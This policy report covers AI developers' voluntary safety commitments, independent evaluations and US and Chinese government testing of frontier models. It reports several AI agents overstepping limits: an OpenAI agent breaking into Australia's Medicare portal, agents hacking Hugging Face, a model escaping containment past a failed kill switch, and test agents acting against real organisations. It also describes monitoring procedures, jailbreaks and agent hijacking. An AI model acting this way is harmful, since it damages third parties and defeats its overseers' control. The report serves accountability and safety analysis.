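The Biden White House collected voluntary commitments from sixteen companies, none of them Chinese, between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen. The top six scored at least 66 per cent, and all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 generally did better than those that signed two months later. Because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, the researchers suspected that the commitments already suited the first group's business practices. If so, high scores partly reflect promises that required little change.

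The *AI Safety Index* is broader and includes three Chinese companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five companies also answered a survey. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked.

| Company | Home country | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Overall |
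|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK (US-owned) | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | F | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | US | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The failing companies come from three continents, and no European developer has scored highly despite Europe's strict law. The Chinese grades need more careful interpretation because Chinese companies send their security assessments to a regulator, and a study of public documents will probably miss some of their work. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this problem. The institute concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to their country's rules than to their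 own initiative.

The institute also admits that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are true. For instance, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Its index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. About two weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare portal. The reviewers could not have learned of this from public documents, because OpenAI itself did not record the incident until August.

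### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. It used to commit Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did, but the third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some companies had made them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

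These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic and the other three had signed. The signatories promised to stop when risks pass their own thresholds, with no exception for competition. A developer could argue that a model adds little risk when a rival already sells one like it, and in a particular case that may be correct. But if every developer accepts this argument, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

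Anthropic maintained that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause that many companies would join. The Future of Life Institute notes that both proposals require well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under verifiable terms. Neither company has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

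On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that the organisers cited the February decision. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories were safety researchers and others wanted faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do. Their criticism is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, because the best overall grade was a C+.

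### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had a more immediate reason to stop. In the summer of 2026 its agents hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. On 7 August the company also concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued. It also extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing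 power needed to run the monitored models.

Under the August rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work. An agent could keep going for up to an hour after the system detects the activity. The monitors also read the model's written reasoning, but Fortune (2026) cited research showing that this reasoning does not always reveal what a model is trying to do.

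A month later, on 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

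OpenAI published stricter rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that excludes the time taken to decide to give the order, which was the slow part of the August procedure. The automatic stop described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Announces Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026) may be more useful. It halts work if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

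OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those aviation and nuclear companies make. OpenAI calls the safety case standard an aspiration, so it does not bind the company for now.

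By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This count does not support a fair comparison between companies, because OpenAI found incidents by searching billions of past runs, and a developer that does not search will have none to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had gained access to real organisations' systems during tests.

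### The Medicare breach

The Australian case shows what can go wrong between finding an incident and telling the victim. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, retrieved non-public statistics and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

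Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the delays from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
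| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have all heard | 92 |

The first 54 days of delay reflect weak monitoring. The next 29 are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew what had happened and only had to send a message. If the incident had fallen under the EU's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. California's 15-day rule would have given it until 27 August. But those reports go to officials in Brussels and California, so neither rule would have guaranteed that Australia was told.

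Australian government staff then added to the delay, taking almost 36 hours to see the email and another week to inform everyone who needed to know. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

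Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He promised to give immediate notice in future and to review agent tests going back to November 2025, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). He also supported making such reports mandatory. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days, though he said it had found no such breach.

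### What METR saw at Anthropic

A company's disclosures show only what it looks for and chooses to publish. METR, a non-profit evaluator, got a much closer view of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation and the use of AI in research. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

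METR looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because models could improve faster than people can test them. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

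Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR did have the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

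Close access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The difference is small, but a factor of two was the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models.

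In May, METR (2026) had also judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access again after that criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised the company for allowing the investigation, but regretted the redactions and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

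Still, Anthropic controlled the terms. It cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR (2026) disclosed that, for an earlier test of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's summary before both sides approved it. METR had access to that model for ten business days, half the minimum that the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations.

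### Do company promises survive competition?

Critics argue that voluntary commitments will fail when they matter most. A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses, while its rivals can release equally dangerous models and take its customers. A pause also gives up more progress as development speeds up. If METR's central estimate is right, a two-week pause at Anthropic now gives up as much progress as a four-week pause did before October 2025. Companies can also rewrite their own commitments, as Anthropic did.

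OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence on the other side. It paused twice, disclosed embarrassing incidents and used a lot of computing power for monitoring. But both pauses followed failures, and neither stopped all of its work. They show that a company will stop some work for a couple of weeks to repair a known fault, which is much easier than holding back a profitable model for six months while a competitor sells one. The cancelled release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product.

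Defenders can also argue that laws are replacing promises. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet California's law and the EU's Code. California and the EU can both impose fines, but California mostly enforces the frameworks that developers write themselves, so it cannot enforce a promise to pause once a company deletes it. The EU can question the framework itself, so its law better addresses the problem of competition, at least for models sold in Europe.

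### Countries that had no part in the commitments

Most countries where people use these models had no role in writing the developers' safety commitments. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anthropic could drop its pledge in February without any government's consent, and any country that had relied on the pledge had no way to object.

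Australia was better placed than most countries. It had signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, it has a safety institute, and OpenAI wants to invest there, but it still waited 83 days for an email. A smaller country with no safety institute and little to offer an AI company should expect worse unless the company's new notification rules work as promised. Refusing to buy OpenAI's products would not have stopped the agent from entering the portal, because it was an internal model that no customer could use.

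Governments can still reduce their dependence on goodwill. A ministry that buys an AI service can write into the contract a deadline for reporting incidents and a duty to tell the ministry when the developer weakens its safety framework. Small buyers have little bargaining power, so several might negotiate together, and WAICO could organise that among its members. But contracts protect only customers. To cover a case like Australia's, a country needs a law that makes any developer report when its model breaks into a system there. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

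Chinese developers have published fewer safety commitments, so a country that chooses their models would have to get the missing information from the developer or do more of the testing itself. Whichever supplier it uses, it should also give developers an emergency contact that someone monitors at all hours. Services Australia had a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

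## What government safety tests of American and Chinese models show

In US government tests from 2025 and 2026, the best Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones. The gap was widest in cyberattacks and software engineering, and almost absent in school-level mathematics. Chinese models also tended to have weaker safeguards, although Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted some kinds of attack better than earlier Chinese models. Research institutions in China have tested models from both countries, but China does not belong to the international network of safety institutes. Governments have an interest in how a rival's products score. Anyone can also alter an open-weight model after testing.

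### How a safety institute tests a model

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a fairly typical evaluation.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but had not yet published its weights when the institutes tested it, and its hosting of the model restricted which tests they could run. The institutes chose to measure only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using two tests. ExploitBench is a public set of 41 tasks. In each task, a model receives a flawed version of the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and must build the most powerful attack it can. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps.

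The institutes estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the network attack, and compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and several American models. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the most capable American models step 28.5. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026), later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 16 would not mean finishing half the work.

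A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat their runs. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it is capable of doing so. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

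When an institute tests a model before release, the developer can still fix what the testers find. American developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. CAISI, which was housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

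Testing can also cause harm. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". An institute that tests dangerous abilities needs containment at least as good as a developer's.

### Four testing bodies and their powers

| Body | Legal power over developers | Present role |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Tests models by agreement with companies and develops testing methods |
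| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | None | Tests American models by agreement and assesses Chinese ones |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access to a model and order changes | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None | Represents Chinese research institutions in international discussions |

The British institute's influence comes from its expertise. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing American and Chinese frontier systems requires this kind of technical credibility more than it requires competition. That credibility probably helps the institute get access to models, but companies can ignore findings they dislike.

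In May 2026 the American centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But a month later Trump's order on frontier models gave the main decision to the NSA, and the agencies that design the review only have to consult the Commerce Department (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies.

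By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The public may therefore not see another detailed American evaluation for some time.

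The US government has stronger tools than voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Because the government has this power, a developer's cooperation with the testers is somewhat less voluntary than it appears in the agreements.

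Because the EU AI Office's findings can lead to a fine, companies have more reason to contest them, and the office has more reason to document its methods.

China's association has no close foreign equivalent. It is a coalition without regulatory powers, and its individual members do most of the research on frontier risks. Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutions launched it around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

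### How far behind the Chinese models were

Five evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026 cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI makes the GPT models in the table, and Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos.

| Date | Chinese models | Main comparison models | Result on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best US model solved over 20 per cent more cyber and software tasks |
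| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to a US model about 6 months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (cyber only, with the UK) | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the US models |

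NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and the best American model won on almost all of them. The gap was less consistent in later tests. In December CAISI reported that GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent. On problems from a Stanford mathematics competition for schools, Kimi scored slightly higher, with 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8.

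In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined such results into a single number. Its method comes from school examinations, and gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty. The odds of success depend only on the difference between the two. CAISI scaled the scores so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of

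10^((1260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 per cent chance of success. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an older American model at DeepSeek's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The method assumes that the stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task, which is only roughly true. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 tied at 96 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, but GPT-5.5 led by 78 per cent to 44 on a private software test and by 71 to 32 on a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the puzzles from a subset of them. The gap would matter much more to a ministry that wanted help finding flaws in its own networks than to one that wanted a mathematics tutor.

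DeepSeek's own technical report rated the model level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tasks that could not have leaked into DeepSeek's training data. But the figure still depends on which abilities are counted. CAISI weighted five areas equally, and a suite with more science and less hacking would have shown a smaller gap.

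CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December in overall ability and one from February in cyberattacks. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyberattacks. The overall gap has fallen from eight months to six, but this is weak evidence that China is catching up, because the models came from different companies and CAISI had changed some of its benchmarks. Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because if American models start to improve faster, a Chinese model can stay eight months behind while the gap in ability grows.

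Kimi K3 still appears to be far behind leading American models at the most dangerous cyberattack tasks. In ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models that the institutes did not name.

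UK AISI has also studied how far open-weight models in general trail closed ones in cyberattacks. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 465* (2026), the gap is shrinking, which leaves defenders "a short window to prepare". The gap was smaller on narrow cyber tasks than on another part of the testing, which Clark took as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, so that interpretation warrants some caution.

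The gap may be smaller for criminals than these scores suggest, because CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards off, and the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 in the form CAISI tested.

### Safeguards and political answers

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also run filters around the model on its own servers. People who download an open-weight model get the trained refusals but not the filters.

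In September 2025 CAISI tested these refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past them. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on American frontier models.

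GLM-5.2 did considerably better nine months later. CAISI tested it with the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none worked. American closed models still resisted for longer than GLM-5.2 against attacks that an automated system had tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it did not refuse any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a harmful purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop such work either. Security researchers legitimately build such attacks to show that a flaw needs fixing, so a model that always refused would be less useful to defenders.

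GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that made up plausible but wrong answers could look as dangerous as one with real expertise.

The comparison also depends on filters, because CAISI ran the American models with their public filters and the Chinese models without any. This is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between an American online service and a Chinese model run on its own computers. But it does not show which developer trained its model more carefully, or how safe Z.ai's own online service is, since CAISI did not test that service.

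CAISI also tests political content. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. China's rules for public chatbots reward the answers this test penalises, so no model is likely to do well with both governments. The results would matter most to schools and news services.

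### Chinese tests of frontier risk

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a study applying its framework of yellow and red lines to American and Chinese models. The study covered seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between agents.

No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. An updated report in 2026 re-examined five of the seven dangers.

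The laboratory is state-backed and builds models, so it has its own interests, but its results do not simply favour China. It applied the same risk thresholds to both countries' models, and its warning about biological and chemical weapons covered most of them. The 2025 finding on cyberattacks no longer describes Chinese models, since Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack a year later.

Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy that helped write the framework, began publishing results from a monitoring platform in November 2025. The platform covered about 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe, and tested them for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its risk index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with the strength of its safeguards. A very capable model that refuses dangerous requests can therefore score better than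 a weaker one that answers them.

Concordia AI produces one of the few regular comparisons of American and Chinese models by an organization that neither builds them nor belongs to a government. It works closely with Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, so it is not entirely independent. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks, which let it cover many models but cannot replace weeks of work by experts with special access to a single model.

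### The international network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Members share methods and run joint tests, but the network has no power over companies.

The best-known joint exercise, led by Singapore, tested how well safeguards work in different languages. Members tested two open-weight models, one from Google and one from the French company Mistral, in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The testers also found that automated graders made enough mistakes to need human checks. A later exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud.

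These findings matter most to countries with few testers of their own. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Kiswahili, and an institute in London or Washington might never notice. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show that a model's answers to political questions can also vary between languages.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done, and describes a narrower purpose of making tests more reliable. The change may help keep the United States involved, since its government has rejected global rules but still wants good measurements. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions. Its members met again in Seoul in July 2026.

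China has never been a member of the network, but Chinese researchers do not seem to regard it as hostile. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists the network and its joint testing among American contributions to AI governance. Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report does criticise export controls and "technological blockades", and it calls for a global framework centred on the UN, where China would have a formal role from the start.

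The network's members have tested open-weight models without needing a developer's permission, so they can easily include Chinese ones. But because China is not a member, Chinese experts have no formal say in how the network designs its tests and do not share the experience of running them.

### What can distort the results

The US government wants American models to win customers abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the testing centre, presented the September 2025 results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's public record is also lopsided, because under the 2025 action plan it is to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, while much of what it learns from American companies before they release models stays confidential.

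Still, CAISI has published several results that did not suit this message. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35 per cent less to run than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than other Chinese models, and it checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' scores. The political pressure shows more clearly in Lutnick's statements and in which models the centre chose to write about than in its measurements, though the White House's new reporting arrangement could change that.

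Scores also depend on how testers run a model. GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI gave the model 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in its assessment of 8 July, but 24 per cent in a joint report with UK AISI two weeks later. A small change in the set-up could explain the difference. American models scored far higher, so this doesn't affect the conclusion about them, but a gap of two or three points between two Chinese models would mean very little.

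A safety test of an open-weight model applies only to the version tested, because users can alter the model afterwards. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Closed models can change too, but their developers control the changes.

A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A developer could train a model to behave badly only in rare circumstances that testers never try, but no test can rule this out for any model, including American ones. Researchers can at least examine the weights of a Chinese open-weight model, whereas foreign customers of a closed American model have to trust the developer.

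### Results that both sides could check

Chinese and American officials are most likely to accept results that each side can reproduce. ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's weights are both public, so a laboratory in Shanghai could repeat CAISI's test and publish its own score. Z.ai published no results on cyberattacks, agent hijacking or safeguards, so there are no Chinese results to check the American figures against.

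The American models' scores are much harder to verify. Chinese testers cannot obtain GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview with the outer safeguards switched off, so they have to rely on the scores CAISI reports. Private benchmarks are also hard to verify, because the secrecy that keeps their tasks out of training data also prevents a rival government from checking whether the tasks are fair.

The two governments will probably never agree on political content, and China has little reason to accept an estimate of how many months its models lag behind American ones when that estimate depends on Washington's choice of benchmarks. Agreement on biological risk looks more promising. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out biological risk for most models from either country, and CAISI found that Chinese models answered sensitive questions more often than American ones. The tests measured different things,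 but both results support closer testing of Chinese models for biological risk.

Countries without a safety institute could benefit from such checks even if the two governments never formally recognise each other's tests. Veronika Blablová suggested in the CEIAS collection that WAICO could encourage more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. In the meantime, a government choosing a model can give more weight to dangers that both American and Chinese testers report. It should also test the exact version it plans to run, with its own filters and in its own languages, since the published results may not apply to that version.

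## How widely open-weight models are used, and the dispute over releasing them

Chinese companies make the world's most downloaded open-weight models, with 41 per cent of downloads from the main public library in the year to March 2026. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use them. Chinese officials call open-source AI an international public good. Critics of open release say that a developer cannot recall published weights, stop users from removing the safeguards or see what people do with the model. The dispute is not simply between China and the United States, because American companies also publish open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of their strongest models closed.

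### China's public-good argument

The economist Alicia García Herrero writes in the CEIAS collection that Xi Jinping, opening the Shanghai conference in July 2026, urged the world to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and presented China as a provider of international public goods. China's 2025 action plan had used similar language, and the WAICO agreement makes an open-source ecosystem one of the organisation's functions. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a longer version of this argument from a Chinese research institute, which describes Qwen and DeepSeek as available worldwide without geopolitical conditions, and American open models as a way of locking users in.

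The argument is that open models make AI cheaper, that they free countries from dependence on foreign suppliers, and that everyone gains when developers share their work.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can shut anyone out. A file of model weights comes close, since copying it costs almost nothing and the developer cannot take it back. But the computers that run it are ordinary private goods. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro Released* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. If each parameter takes up half a byte, which is a common way of compressing a model, the weights fill

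2.78 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.39 × 10^12 bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes

A ministry would need 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model, while a Qwen model with 600 million parameters would fit on a phone. Almost anyone can therefore run small open-weight models cheaply, but only organisations that can afford to buy or rent the hardware can run large ones.

The claim about independence is partly right. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides, and can adapt it to local data under its own laws. But it still depends on the developer for the next version, and can fall behind without it. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee wrote in November 2026 that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

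China also benefits from releasing open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which low prices and open release bring in users, whose work helps improve the models and attracts still more users. According to the House chairs, China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". A policy that serves China's interests can also help users abroad, such as a hospital in Zambia.

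### Downloads and derived models

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest library of open models, reported in March that Chinese models had received 41 per cent of its downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a larger Chinese share, 56 per cent, in a narrower count that tracked about 1,500 major language models from November 2023 to March 2026. It attributed 1.15 billion downloads to Chinese developers, 723 million to American ones and 163 million to European ones. Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in late July 2025.

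Derived models are stronger evidence of interest than downloads, because making one takes work. For example, a law firm might retrain a published model on its own contracts and publish the result. Chinese models were the basis for 10 per cent of new derived models in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026, and nearly all of those used Qwen.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
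| Downloads of all kinds of model | Year to March 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of major language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| New models derived from major language models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |

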